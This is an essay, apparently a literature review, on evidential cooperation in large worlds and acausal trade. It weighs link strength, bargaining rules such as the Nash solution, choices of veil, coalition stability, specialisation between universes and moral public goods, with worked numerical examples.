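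*Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, a 2023 post, accepts that any human should in theory take part in ECL but questions whether this should change what anyone does. It should do so only if people have linked counterparts with different values, can find out what those values are and how common each one is, and can tell which actions would serve them. The post argues that the case for each condition rests on very questionable premises. Its author has since added a disclaimer that the post may not reflect his current views and that DiGiovanni makes the same case better.

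### The appeal to numbers

Advocates of ECL usually answer doubts about any particular link by pointing to the size of the universe. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to ECL, explains that most of the universe is probably too far away for us ever to reach, even at the speed of light. The universe may also be infinite. Advocates argue that even a very weak influence on each agent would add up across so many agents.

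*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a companion piece of objections and replies, distinguishes two ways in which an influence could be weak. You might shift every agent's behaviour slightly, and these shifts add up. Or you might have a small chance of changing each agent's decision completely. An example from Oesterheld illustrates the second case. A box contains a million balls, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of being blue, independently of the rest. You can be practically certain that the box contains between 900 and 1,100 blue balls.

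This depends on the chances being roughly independent. If instead there is a one-in-1,000 chance that all the balls are blue, and otherwise none are, the average number of blue balls is still 1,000, but the box almost certainly contains none. Anyone who acts on the average is then betting on that one-in-1,000 chance. The companion piece grants this, but treats it as an unlikely view to hold unless one is already very confident in causal decision theory.

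That seems too quick, because if DiGiovanni is right about how decisions work, he is right about agents everywhere, so your links to agents with other values will tend to be either all real or all illusory. A commenter on *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, a copy of the piece on another forum, made a related point about outcomes. Linked agents will tend to share biases and face the same difficulties, such as the difficulty of making AI safe, so the law of large numbers applies only after you consider separately each way these common factors might turn out.

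In Treutlein's model, your influence over exact copies of yourself affects what you should do, because a copy who compromises is one fewer agent working on your cause. The companion piece suggests that this influence is irrelevant, since copies already share your values. If the universe doubles in size, so does the number of agents whose help you stand to gain, but also the number of like-minded agents whose effort you stand to lose. A large universe makes it likely that some linked agents with other values exist, and it makes your own local sacrifice trivial, which is what turned 4 against 4.5 into 22 against 18. But it can't make up for links that are systematically weaker between agents with different values.

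Advocates have a better reply to the worry that links are narrow, which is that even a limited cluster of linked agents may contain a wide range of values. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* allows that decision-making processes may fall into several clusters, with no influence between them. Influence may also fail where the other side already knows too much. If a distant superintelligence has worked out everything we will do, our actions may look fixed from its point of view, so it cannot influence them. But if the agents in a cluster hold roughly the same mix of values as evolved civilisations in general, one can help them without knowing exactly who they are.

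Influence also doesn't have to run both ways between the same two agents. Suppose Alice influences Bob, Bob influences Charlie, and Charlie influences Alice. The companion piece tentatively advises Alice to help Charlie. If each agent helps whoever influences them, Bob will help Alice, and her choice to help Charlie is evidence that Bob will do so. This is convenient for a pool, because you don't need to help the same members who help you.

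In a conversation that the piece reports, Oesterheld guessed that having everyone in a similar decision situation act on ECL would be worth as much to him as giving those of them who share his values 1.5 to 5 times their present resources. That would be a large gain, but it is a personal estimate and already includes his guess about how strong the links are.

### Committing to something more general

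Agents in different parts of the universe will also have very different options, so it is unclear which of their actions should count as matching. According to the companion piece, some have concluded in unpublished work that this problem is severe enough to make ECL irrelevant. The proposed solution is to find an action almost any agent could take, such as committing to do its best, from now on, for the combined values of everyone it cooperates with in this way. This would help if such commitments are possible and if agents are in reasonably similar positions when they decide whether to make one. DiGiovanni's worry would then have less force, because the agents would be answering the same abstract question before considering what they would have to give up.

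One reader called the assumption of similar positions "a huge crux" and did not accept it. Intending to serve many values is different from making one's future self do so. Suppose the reader later gets a chance to do something much better for a broad range of other values than for the reader's own. Taking that chance would be evidence that agents in a similar concrete situation do the same. The reader doubted that it would also be evidence about whether agents at the earlier stage had made the general commitment, because the later self would know it had not decided by maximising that broad range of values.

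People can also bind themselves in cruder ways, such as by spending time in communities with different values until they share those values. The reader was wary of making an irreversible change because of such a complicated argument. Also, the more specific the plan, the fewer agents elsewhere are deciding whether to adopt anything like it.

The same difficulty affects the person who has to pay out the insurance. A general policy of helping losers may be linked to the policies of a great many agents. But when A has to pay, she already knows that she is rich, and she is deciding only whether to give away these 37.5 units. Unless she is updateless or has committed herself in advance, her link to the others depends on how closely their decisions are linked to that narrower one.

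Another reader noticed that thinking about a link can break it. Suppose you know that you and someone else are very similar, except that you are reasoning about ECL and she is not. That difference may determine what you do, so you need reason to believe that your current thinking, including this worry, is linked to hers. The reader thought that finding such a reason would be much like the mutual modelling that acausal traders need, which takes away some of ECL's advantage of not having to predict anyone in detail.

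### Two estimates of one link

Even if A and B are similar, they may disagree about how strongly they are linked, and it is not clear that either would be mistaken. To judge the strength of the link, A has to compare what B would do if she gives with what B would do if she keeps everything. She will make only one of these choices, so she can check her prediction for that choice but never for the other.

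If A and B disagree about whether a theorem is true, a proof can settle the matter, and over time the one with worse instincts will be wrong more often and can improve. But no calculation can show whether the theorem would still hold if the second digit of pi were a 9, because that supposition contradicts the mathematics used in the calculation. A is asking the same kind of question when she asks what B's reasoning would produce if her own reasoning came out differently. Both of them might become excellent at predicting real mathematics and still have different habits for answering such questions.

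This could stop them from cooperating without either ever finding out why. Suppose A is considering a promise to share. She studies how B thinks, concludes that B would respond badly, and doesn't make the promise. B had predicted that she herself would respond in kind, so she is surprised when A makes no promise. Because A never made the promise, neither prediction is tested, and the two may repeat the same failure indefinitely.

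When the parties disagree about how strongly they are linked, the lower estimate determines whether there is any insurance. For example, if A puts the link at 0.8 and B puts it at 0.4, the formula for A's transfer implies that A is willing to give 23.8 units when rich and B is willing to give nothing. Once A realises that B will give nothing, she has no reason to give either.

A and B might remedy this by talking, if they can, but a statement such as "I will share if you will" helps only a listener who already has a view about how someone who says it would behave in each case. They could adopt a rule based on proofs, like the one that uses Payor's Lemma, but each would first have to judge how the other would respond to her adopting it. They could each occasionally give at random, which would provide some evidence about the option they normally reject. This could get them out of a bad pattern,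 but it could also disrupt a good one, and it doesn't help with a deal that comes up only once. Perhaps the gains from cooperating are large enough that successful agents tend to develop the same habits of judgement, but nobody knows how strong that pressure is.

Treutlein describes a similar circularity. A player would like to first work out what each action indicates about other agents, then choose the best action. But the other agents are trying to do the same, and their conclusions depend partly on how the player is disposed to respond to them. The player therefore has to make some of its choices while still working out its beliefs. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft, said this was connected to some of his doubts about whether ECL has practical implications for humans.

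### What would have to be known

Settling these disputes requires an account of when two different reasoners' choices count as linked, and how strongly. Treutlein sets this question aside at the outset. Spohn explains dependence between players by an earlier cause that influenced them both, but distant agents have no such shared history. Treutlein suggests that the similarity of their reasoning might count as a more abstract common cause, or that the dependence might be purely logical. Functional decision theory relies on such logical connections, but nobody has formalised the theory clearly enough to say whether they hold between near-copies as well as exact copies.

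The link strength in the formula is the connection that remains between A's and B's choices after A has taken account of everything she knows about herself, so observing how often similar agents choose alike would not be enough to measure it. In a standard example from decision theory, a woman knows that smokers often get cancer, but only because a single inherited condition tends to cause both the cancer and the smoking. Once she notices that she wants to smoke, she already has the relevant evidence, and she learns nothing more about her health by smoking. Similarly, A and B might nearly always make the same choice and still have a link strength of zero, if A can tell from her own inclinations what B will do before she has decided anything.

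An account that put this number close to 1 for any two careful reasoners, whatever their values, would answer DiGiovanni, and A and B could then recover most of what a contract would have given them. If the number were instead near 1 for like-minded reasoners and near 0 for everyone else, A would have reason to give only when the other side had almost nothing and would benefit greatly from her units.

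## Whose veil, and who sets the terms

A perfect link guarantees that each party gives if the other does, but it does not determine how much they give. The amount was obvious for A and B because their positions mirrored each other. When the parties have unequal prospects, the amount depends on how much they imagine themselves not knowing. An updateless agent judges policies from an earlier standpoint, but the policy that looked best a year ago may differ from the one that looked best ten years ago.

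### One race, several veils

In Moorhouse's race between the US and China for 10,000 units, where utility is logarithmic, the US expects a utility of 4*p* from racing if its chance of winning is *p*, and China expects 4(1 − *p*). If they divide the prize by the Nash bargaining solution, the US's share *x* is the one that maximises

(log *x* − 4*p*) × (log(10,000 − *x*) − 4(1 − *p*)).

The results below are an illustration, not a published finding.

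| Favourite's chance of winning | Favourite's share | Underdog's share | Worth to each side, judged from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 8,847 | 1,153 | 3,194 |
| 99% | 9,847 | 153 | 1,227 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1 | 100 |

The last column is for a country that has an even chance of becoming the favourite or the underdog and does not yet know which. It gives the guaranteed amount that the country would value as much as this gamble between the two shares.

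Each of the first three rows shows an agreement that both sides would accept behind some veil. In the last row nothing is hidden, so the winner has no reason to give anything up. Two perfectly linked rivals who judged the deal at 90 percent odds would both gain and would keep to their terms, but those terms would still be far from the equal split they would have chosen earlier.

A surprise winner can also have to give up most of what it won. With these utilities, the best deal fixes each side's share regardless of who wins. If the underdog had a 10 percent chance and wins, it has to hand over 8,847 of its 10,000 units because it used to be the weaker side.

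The definition of an updateless agent leaves open how early a state of knowledge the agent should reason from, and even odds between two countries is already a fairly late one. Suppose that, at an earlier point, ten countries each had the same chance of winning everything. The Nash solution would then give each country 1,000 units, so an American winner would owe the other nine a total of 9,000 units, even though eight of them never entered the race. Harsanyi and Rawls faced a similar choice when they disagreed about how thick the veil should be.

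### Before anyone exists

The widest veil hides even who will exist. Armstrong imagines a *waiting soul* for each set of values, a disembodied negotiator that bargains before the universe begins. If agents 1 and 2 have utility functions *u*₁ and *u*₂ and exist with probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂, their souls might agree on the seemingly impartial rule that whoever comes to exist should maximise *u*₁ + *u*₂. This rule gives an agent that will almost certainly never exist the same weight as one that almost certainly will, and an agent's weight drops from full to nothing when its probability of existing reaches zero. Equal weights also require a list of all possible agents, and it is unclear how to make one. Their preferences may also cancel out, since for every possible agent who would restore old buildings, there may be another who would pull them down.

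Armstrong therefore prefers to weight each soul by its chance of existing, so that the shared goal is *q*₁*u*₁ + *q*₂*u*₂. Agent 1, if it exists, then helps agent 2 until adding one more unit of *u*₂ would reduce *u*₁ by *q*₂/*q*₁ units. If the two agents are equally likely to exist, this ratio is 1, even when both are very unlikely. They therefore help each other as much as if both were sure to exist, and there is no double decrease.

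Under *existing souls*, by contrast, an agent counts only if it exists at some point in the universe. Let *I*₁ be 1 if agent 1 exists and 0 otherwise, and define *I*₂ likewise. The shared goal becomes *I*₁*u*₁ + *I*₂*u*₂. An agent that exists now discounts the other's utility by the chance that the other exists too, and the double decrease returns. If only one of them can ever exist, it owes the other nothing, so the person who restores old buildings can ignore the hedge-lover who might have been born instead. Armstrong also considers multiplying each term by the agent's probability of existing, which favours the agent more likely to exist.

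To see how much these rules differ, suppose agent 1 has an 80 percent chance of existing and agent 2 has a 20 percent chance, independently. As in Armstrong's earlier example, an agent that gives the other *x* units of utility loses *x*²/2 units of its own. The table shows each agent's expected gain given that it exists.

| Rule | Agent 1 gives | Agent 2 gives | Agent 1's expected gain | Agent 2's expected gain |
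|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights: *u*₁ + *u*₂ | 1 | 1 | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| Waiting souls: *q*₁*u*₁ + *q*₂*u*₂ | 0.25 | 4 | +0.77 | −7.80 |
| Existing souls: *I*₁*u*₁ + *I*₂*u*₂ | 0.20 | 0.80 | +0.14 | −0.16 |
| Existing souls, weighted: *q*₁*I*₁*u*₁ + *q*₂*I*₂*u*₂ | 0.05 | 3.20 | +0.64 | −5.08 |
| Nash solution, with no trade as the fallback | 0.32 | 0.50 | +0.05 | +0.13 |

Only the Nash solution leaves both agents better off than if nobody had traded. Under the waiting souls' rule, agent 2 gives up 8 for an expected return of 0.2. Its soul could have foreseen this loss before the universe began, so it is hard to see why the soul would have agreed to those weights.

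Armstrong expects some agents to join a trading network only if they gain from it after looking at who else is, or might be, in it. Their disagreement point is no trade at all. This makes the double decrease worse, because agents who would have accepted a loss under one of the other rules now stay out, leaving everyone else with fewer partners.

### Bargaining by strength

Weights can also depend on power. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik imagines deep ecologists and animal welfarists racing to control the first artificial general intelligence. The ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, while the welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so if they are equally strong, each expects 50 from fighting. But they could agree to remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with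 those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals don't depend on. Tomasik supposes that each side might value this compromise at 60.

He also applies the Nash solution to an 80-20 balance of power. The following numbers illustrate a simple version of the case and are not his. Suppose the two sides can adopt the 60-60 compromise in part of the world and let one side have its way in the rest. The ecologists now expect 80 from fighting and the welfarists expect 20. Under the Nash solution, they adopt the compromise in about 42 percent of the world and the ecologists have their way in the rest. This deal is worth about 83 to the ecologists and 25 to the welfarists. Someone who did not know which side she would be on would prefer 60-60, but the ecologists would refuse it because they expect 80 without any deal.

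Tomasik concludes that bargains are "necessarily weighted by power", although any party's own values may count everyone equally. He cites the political scientist James Fearon, who similarly argues that two states with perfect information should always prefer a settlement to war, and that its terms would roughly match each side's chance of winning.

This holds for parties who know their own strength and insist on doing at least as well as they would by fighting. If the ecologists are updateless and judge the deal from a time when either side might have become the stronger, they can accept 60. They would have to ignore how strong they are, just as A has to ignore that she is rich.

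Assessing a party's power also involves forecasting how it will change. Tomasik thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering is small now but could grow a lot, so he would not accept an early compromise that offered it too little. He compares this to startup founders deciding whether to sell. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012. Anyone who weights parties by power must therefore choose between the power they have today and the power they can expect later.

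### What counts as an equal gain

Two parties can agree about the odds and still disagree about what division would be fair. Oesterheld wants to weight the participants' shared utility function so that each gains equally from compromise, but comparing their gains requires a common unit of measurement. The table applies several rules to the race at 90 percent odds. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a well-known alternative to Nash's, gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could have had.

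| Rule | Favourite's share | Underdog's share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on the two utilities | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Equal gains in units of resources | 6,989 | 3,011 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | 8,489 | 1,511 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 8,847 | 1,153 |
| Weights in proportion to the chance of winning | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Equal gains in utility | 9,994 | 6 |

The last rule is so harsh because the favourite already expects a utility of 3.6 out of a possible 4. It cannot gain more than 0.4, so the underdog may not gain more than that either, and 0.4 takes it from about 2.5 units to about 6. (Oesterheld would first put the utility functions on a common scale. There are several ways to do so, and they can give different answers.)

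At even odds, every rule in the table gives each side 5,000 units. This is a good reason to consider what Oesterheld calls updateless weights. If the US and China agreed to base their weights on what they knew before either had pulled ahead, they could divide the prize equally without agreeing on a theory of fairness. But many parties were never in symmetrical positions, and for them the choice of rule matters from the start.

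### The case for the Nash solution

Treutlein argues against choosing a compromise by rescaling everyone's utility function and adding up the results, because this can leave some participants worse off than if they had not cooperated. He illustrates this with an example adapted from Armstrong. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend them on either person's goals. Alice's utility is the total number of units spent on her goals. Bob's goals have diminishing returns, and each person who spends *r* units on them raises his utility by √(2*r*). If each spends everything on their own goals, Alice gets a utility of 10 and Bob gets about 3.16.

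Both can do better, because a few of Alice's units would add a lot to Bob's utility, and he could repay her with units that add little to it. But if they maximise the sum of their utilities, each spends half a unit on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, which gives Alice 14 and Bob only 2. If we double every number on Bob's utility scale, maximising the sum gives Alice 11 and Bob the equivalent of 4 on the old scale, although nothing about either of them has changed.

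The Nash solution avoids both problems. Whatever the utility scales, Alice and Bob each spend about 1.85 units on Bob's goals, which gives Alice 11.3 and Bob 3.84. John Nash showed that his solution is the only one that satisfies four conditions. It leaves no option that would make everyone better off, treats parties in symmetrical positions alike, does not depend on how each party's utility is scaled, and stays the same if options the parties would not have chosen are removed.

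These conditions are also useful to agents who cannot communicate. Treutlein suggests that the Nash solution could serve as a *Schelling point*, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. If humans settle on a simple rule with good arguments behind it, similar agents elsewhere will plausibly settle on the same one. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution weakens this argument because it also rests on a short list of plausible conditions, and an agent on its own can't easily tell which list its counterparts will find more natural.

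The Nash solution also needs a disagreement point, and agents who never negotiate cannot observe one. The obvious choice is whatever happens if each agent pursues only its own goals, which in the race means that somebody wins everything. But if the US and China instead used their present holdings of 10 units each as the disagreement point, the Nash solution would give each of them 5,000 units even when the US had a 90 percent chance of winning.

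Treutlein also considers a *threat point*, where each player chooses what it would do without a deal so as to strengthen its bargaining position, for instance by planning to damage the other's goals. He shows that starting from threats can lead to a bargain that is worse than if everyone had pursued their own goals. He thinks coercion should be irrelevant to evidential cooperation, because nobody makes explicit threats. But he admits that threats might matter for the same reason bargaining does, since agents who work out what a bargain would look like may also work out what each side could have threatened.

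### Groups that do better on their own

A bargain between two parties either succeeds or fails as a whole. With more parties, some may prefer to leave and make a deal among themselves. Treutlein finds that the Nash solution is sometimes unstable in this way.

For example, suppose many planets each have a race like the one described earlier, the outcomes are independent, each favourite has a 90 percent chance of winning, and resources can move between planets. If everyone joins one large deal, the Nash solution gives each favourite 8,847 units and each underdog 1,153. But the favourites can get more by pooling only with one another. Nine tenths of them win 10,000 units, so if they share everything equally, each gets about 9,000. The underdogs can then pool only with one another, and each gets about 1,000.

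The difference is only about 150 units, but the favourites have no selfish reason to give it up. The new terms also match the rule that weights each side by its chance of winning. In a large market, the freedom to leave pushes the terms towards favouring the strong, even if everyone began with a rule that was slightly kinder to the weak. The lifelong smoker whom Soares would keep out of the cancer pool has the same problem as the weak side here.

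Treutlein asks whether any terms would be safe from such departures. He proves that stable terms always exist if each player's utility is a simple total of what the others do for it, provided that a group that leaves expects the remaining players to choose, from the plans that are efficient for themselves, the one that is worst for the group. If the group instead expects them to go back to pursuing their own goals, there may be no stable terms. One reason is that two players who cooperate can leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

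Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using "everyone pursues their own goals" as the disagreement point, and proposes another that guarantees stability. His results show that agents in a large universe must predict who will cooperate with whom and which rule they will use. If the deal among all of them is unstable, he expects finding the right group to be a difficult problem in itself.

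### Would the parties choose the same terms?

For acausal trade to reproduce an impartial bargain, the parties must judge the deal from the same state of knowledge, compare their utilities in the same way, and assume the same disagreement point. Even then, the terms they agree on may not be impartial. If both sides in the race reason from 90 percent odds, they will agree on 8,847 and 1,153. The result is impartial only if the state of knowledge they choose also gives neither side an advantage.

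If the two sides choose different terms, some of the gains are lost. Treutlein shows that everyone must maximise the same weighted sum to reach an outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. Suppose an American winner reasons from 90 percent odds and would give China 1,153 units, while a Chinese winner reasons from even odds and would give the US 5,000. Judged from even odds, this arrangement is worth as much as a guaranteed 6,651 units to the US and 2,401 to China. A fixed split could have given the US the same 6,651 and China 3,349, so the two sides have a reason to look for common terms. But the US still prefers this arrangement to the equal split that even odds would produce, so it will not adopt even odds just because they are a simpler starting point.

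Tomasik gives some reasons to expect beliefs, at least, to converge. People's starting assumptions depend on their genes and upbringing, and someone who had grown up as you did would share yours. Following the economist Robin Hanson, he argues that if two people have no reason to think either one's starting assumptions are more reliable, both should adopt common ones. A theorem by Robert Aumann then implies that they cannot keep disagreeing about the facts once they know each other's opinions. Tomasik also expects evolutionary pressure to favour agents who reason this way, if it is the right way to reason.

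Powerful agents might also share some goals. A commenter on *acausal normalcy* suggested that they may tend to preserve themselves, keep their values and acquire resources, since they might not otherwise have become powerful. Distant agents could then more easily guess what their partners want. The commenter was very unsure what followed from this, and noted that a being might have become powerful only because the values of its earlier versions had changed.

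Tomasik acknowledges that full agreement about the facts may take more computation than anyone has, and that even some people who accept his general approach to probability deny that everyone must start from the same probabilities. Treutlein's model assumes that everyone does, and he says that dropping this assumption is an important task for later work.

Moving towards someone else's view is also risky if that person doesn't move. In one of Tomasik's examples, Alice thinks there are about 180 countries and Bob thinks there are about 210, when the right number is 195. Their joint decisions depend on the average of their estimates. If Bob alone corrects his estimate to 195, the average falls from 195 to 187.5 and their decisions get worse. Two people who want the same thing can solve this by both moving, but rivals dividing a prize have less reason to, because the one who holds out may get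 better terms.

Two parties can agree on all the facts and still disagree about which veil to use. The US and China, for example, could agree on the odds at every moment of the race but not on which moment's odds should set the terms of the deal. More evidence would not show either to be mistaken. The favourite does better under a late veil and the underdog under an early one, so each has an incentive to commit to its preferred veil first and leave the other to adapt. Armstrong expects agents with different standards of fairness to have particular trouble reaching a deal, and he thinks every added difficulty makes the trading network smaller.

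## Which gains come back and which do not

Even if the US and China are perfectly linked and have the same terms in mind, whether the winner of the race has a reason to share depends on what it wants resources for. The same is true of the other deals Moorhouse describes, over the size of the total and over which claims prove true.

Moorhouse's examples all begin with a signed agreement, so most claims about recovering the gains later are inference. The closest thing to a published list of recoverable gains is in a footnote. *Universes can specialize*, a LessWrong post about trade between universes, suggests there that people might keep deals that look good from behind the veil of ignorance even after the veil has lifted. Such deals might take some power from whoever happens to hold it, reduce risk for people who dislike risk, or give people more influence in futures where more is at stake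 by their own standards. These match Moorhouse's three kinds of gain fairly closely, but the post doesn't explain when anyone would have a reason to keep their side of such a deal.

### Shares of a fixed prize

A winner has a reason to share the prize if it is updateless or cares about the branches where its side lost, but only if it also has diminishing returns within each branch. The table shows why the returns must diminish within each branch, using a race with two branches that are both assumed to be real. The US won 10,000 units in one and was left with 1 in the other.

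| What the US wants | Winner keeps everything | Winners share equally |
|---|---|---|
| A high order of magnitude in each branch, added up | 4 + 0 = 4 | 3.7 + 3.7 = 7.4 |
| As many units as possible across both branches | 10,001 | 10,000 |
| A high order of magnitude for the total across both branches | 4 | 4 |

The first row fits a government that wants its people to be secure wherever they are, and which gains a great deal from sharing. The second fits a movement that wants as many happy lives as possible and doesn't mind where they are lived. Pooling only moves its units around, and the movement loses the one unit it would have kept after a defeat.

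The third row might describe people who want their language to survive somewhere. If only one outcome were going to happen, they would have wanted insurance as much as the government did. But if both branches exist, they already have 10,000 units in one of them, so the language is safe. Believing that the other branches are real therefore gives the government a reason to give up resources but removes these people's reason to do so.

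A party that values every unit of resources equally can still gain by selling insurance to one that dislikes risk. Suppose A in the pooling example now values units this way, while B dislikes risk as much as before. If A gives 30 units when A is rich and B gives 40 when B is rich, A's average rises from 62.5 units to 67.5, and B's average utility rises from 7.5 to 7.58. A would fail to gain from pooling only if her partner also valued every unit equally.

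This could matter a lot in the long run. Forethought gives two reasons to think most spending will eventually serve linear preferences. Very rich people soon satisfy their other desires, so they will spend the rest of their money on any linear preference they have. And people who dislike risk may trade away most of their resources to people who don't, for example by swapping uncertain claims to distant galaxies for something safe nearby. If that is right, insurance over shares is most valuable early on, and later winners will have less reason to provide it.

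### The size of the total

Bob dislikes risk. Under his early deal with Annie, he pays her 30 units if the total is big, and she pays him 8 if it is small. Without a deal, each would decide whether to pay after learning the total.

If there is one branch of each kind, Annie gets a total of 132 units across the two if both pay, compared with 110 if both refuse. Bob's total logarithmic utility rises from 3 to 3.1. As with shares, each therefore has a reason to pay if they are updateless or care about their counterparts in the other branch.

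Nothing travels between the branches. The trade works because Annie and Bob both exist in each branch and differ in how risk-averse they are. If everyone were equally risk-averse, people in the big branch could not relieve poverty in the small one. They could help only by doing something in their own branch that people in the small one care about even when it happens elsewhere, such as protecting a kind of animal or reducing suffering.

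An updateless agent and an agent who cares about all real branches can also make different decisions. Suppose Annie started with even odds and then learns that the total is small in 99 branches out of 100. If she cares about what happens in all of them, she refuses the deal, because she would give up 8 units in 99 branches to receive 30 in one. If she is updateless, she accepts, because she still reasons from even odds.

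In the extreme case, the total is the same in every branch. Political accidents may lead governments to auction the stars in some branches and not in others. But physics doesn't vary between branches, so if spacecraft can't reach the stars in one branch, they can't in any. Then no branch contains a rich Bob who pays Annie, and only an updateless Annie has a reason to pay him.

### Claims that could not have come out otherwise

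Deals about mathematics and morality are always like this. The two mathematicians discussed earlier do research that relies on opposite answers to a conjecture. If someone proves it true, the one who needed it to be true owes the other a payment. But there is no branch in which the conjecture is false and the payment goes the other way, so caring about other branches gives her no reason to pay. She has a reason only if her policy ignores even what has been proved, as the agent would have to do to pay Omega after multiplying 17 by 19.

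She would also need odds to reason from, and an unproved conjecture, unlike a fair coin, has no set odds that two people can agree on. She might have given it a 50 percent chance of being true when she first heard of it and 80 percent after a year's work, while a much better mathematician would have seen at once that it was true. Each of these starting points implies a different payment.

In the moral case, Ben also has much less reason than Ava to keep the deal. He was to give her all 50 of his units if totalism proved true, a one-in-ten chance, in return for 6 of hers if it didn't. From the earlier standpoint, Ava gives up an average of 5.4 units for a gain worth 500 to her, so an updateless Ava would readily hand over her units. Ben gives up an average of 5 units and receives 5.4. If totalism turns out to be true, he has to give up everything he owns in return for 6 units in a situation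 that could never have occurred. Ava has so much to gain that she could offer him better terms, but he would still have to give the impossible situation as much weight as he did when he was uncertain.

Using an AI model as the judge doesn't help much. Its verdict might vary between branches because developers trained it or worded the question differently, so Ava could find real branches with the opposite verdict. But totalism is true either in all of them or in none. If she wants resources to go where they do more good, moving them between branches with different verdicts achieves nothing.

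The gain could come back without any trade if the discovery changed what Ben wanted. If he became convinced of totalism and cared about acting on it, he would spend his 50 units much as Ava would. Moorhouse rules this out by assuming that Ben's motives stay the same. Someone who expects careful thinkers to end up with similar values will be less worried about losing this gain.

### Specialisation between universes

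Besides providing insurance, trade can let universes specialize. *Universes can specialize* gives an example in which, after much reflection, we want as many "widgets" as possible. Our universe may be a poor place to make them, while others, perhaps with different physics and no atoms, might be far better. Ours might be unusually good for making the "diamonds" that people elsewhere want. The post argues that technologically advanced civilisations should simulate other universes to find out what their inhabitants value, cooperate with those who cooperate, and make whatever their own universe is best suited to, which in our case would mean filling most of it with diamonds.

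For example, suppose you want widgets and your universe can produce either 10 widgets or 100 diamonds, while a diamond-lover's universe can produce either 50 widgets or 80 diamonds. If you each make what you want, there are 10 widgets and 80 diamonds. If you each make what the other wants, there are 50 widgets and 100 diamonds. This gain doesn't depend on risk aversion or diminishing returns. It doesn't depend on ignorance either, so it survives when both of you know exactly where you are.

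These gains can also be larger than those from combining two people's goals in one place. Forethought considers two people who each control a galaxy, one who wants pleasure and one who wants freedom. Even if both galaxies gave each of them 99.999 percent of what was possible, neither would do more than twice as well as before. A hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal by a hundred different standards at once. This limit assumes both galaxies suit both goals equally well. The widget-lover exceeds it, doing five times better in the swap, because her own universe was such a poor place for widgets.

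Experts the poster consulted disagreed about how much of the gain would come from specialising. The poster considers goods that serve several values at once less important, partly because there may be nothing that is nearly ideal for two demanding goals. Emery Cooper expected such goods to be very important, since many values concern groups of complex minds and are partly compatible, but also found it plausible that universes with different physics would specialise heavily. DiGiovanni had the impression that people working on acausal trade already accepted specialisation as a baseline.

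The post compares all this to a market. In such a market, if someone far away badly wants a particular pattern placed somewhere in your universe, you can't demand much in return, because others in your universe could make it with just as few resources and would compete for the credit. But the post also suggests that agents might pursue a shared utility function, in which case comparative advantage may not matter. In the example, counting widgets and diamonds equally would lead both universes to make diamonds, 180 in all, and the widget-lover would get nothing. She would have been better off alone, so specialisation helps everyone only if the terms protect each party.

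One reader objected that trade on Earth moves goods to the people who want them, and asked how anybody benefits from something made in a universe that can't send it. The reply was that the argument does depend on caring about what exists in other universes, so someone who wants widgets to use gains nothing from 50 of them elsewhere. Another reader asked why anyone should believe in these universes, and the poster declined to argue the point.

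A more technical objection was that what other universes produce is already fixed, so giving up your own goods can only leave you worse off. The poster answered with Newcomb's problem. The objection has no force against specialisation if the link holds. The critic then argued that societies which give up local benefits will be rare, because societies that do better for themselves are more likely to exist. This seems plausible for societies with rivals nearby, but a civilisation that already controls its whole region is under much less competitive pressure.

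The practical obstacle is knowing what to make. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* argues that small differences in mood or circumstances can change which agents you are linked to, so only extremely accurate, resource-intensive simulations could reveal what those agents value. Someone who acts on a rougher guess is more likely to sacrifice her own goals for nothing. *Universes can specialize* assumes technology that could perhaps overcome this obstacle, but nobody has it now. If reflection eventually leads everyone to the same values, there will also no longer be widget-lovers and diamond-lovers to trade with each other.

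### Goods that many people value

People who partly agree can gain in another way. Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill hers with "self-sims", simulations of herself that nobody else values, or with "consensium", which everybody values and which might be happy, flourishing civilisations. Each person values self-sims a thousand times as much as consensium. Acting independently, they all make self-sims. But if they all switch to consensium, each gets a million times as much of it as she could make herself, and so does a thousand times better by her own standards. This is Forethought's main example of a moral public good.

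A second example includes ordinary needs. Ten billion people share $100 trillion, and each has the utility function

*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*,

where *x* is what she spends on basics such as food and shelter, *y* is what she spends on self-sims, and *g* is what everyone together spends on consensium.

| Who decides | Basics | Self-sims | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with all the money | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
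| Ten billion people, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Someone acting alone spends $400 on basics, because beyond that another dollar of basics adds less than the 0.025 she gets from a dollar of self-sims. She spends the rest on self-sims. When ten billion people act together, each dollar she gives to consensium is matched by everyone else, and the resulting ten billion dollars of consensium are worth 0.05 to her. That is twice the value of a dollar of self-sims, so she buys only $100 of basics and spends the rest on consensium. A group of fewer than five billion would still buy no consensium, since each person values a dollar of self-sims five billion times as much as a dollar of consensium.

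This deal doesn't require anyone to be ignorant of who will win either, but free-riding prevents it, because each person would most like everyone else to pay. Forethought modelled contracts under which each signatory pays $1 if at least 90 percent of people sign. With 1,000 people who value consensium at 1 percent of self-sims, the contract succeeds about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value it at 0.001 percent, the chance of success is 0.001 percent, even though each signatory would get a benefit worth $900 for her $1. Anyone who expects such contracts might also change her own values to stop caring about consensium and let the others pay. Forethought therefore thinks that, on Earth, government taxation is the best way to fund consensium.

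ECL removes the temptation to free-ride. If your choice to buy self-sims is evidence that everyone linked to you does the same, you can't expect them to pay while you keep your money. What matters is the ratio

(linked agents who share your common goal) / (linked agents who share your private goal),

with each agent weighted by the strength of the link. Switching is worthwhile if the ratio is higher than the number of times more you value the private good.

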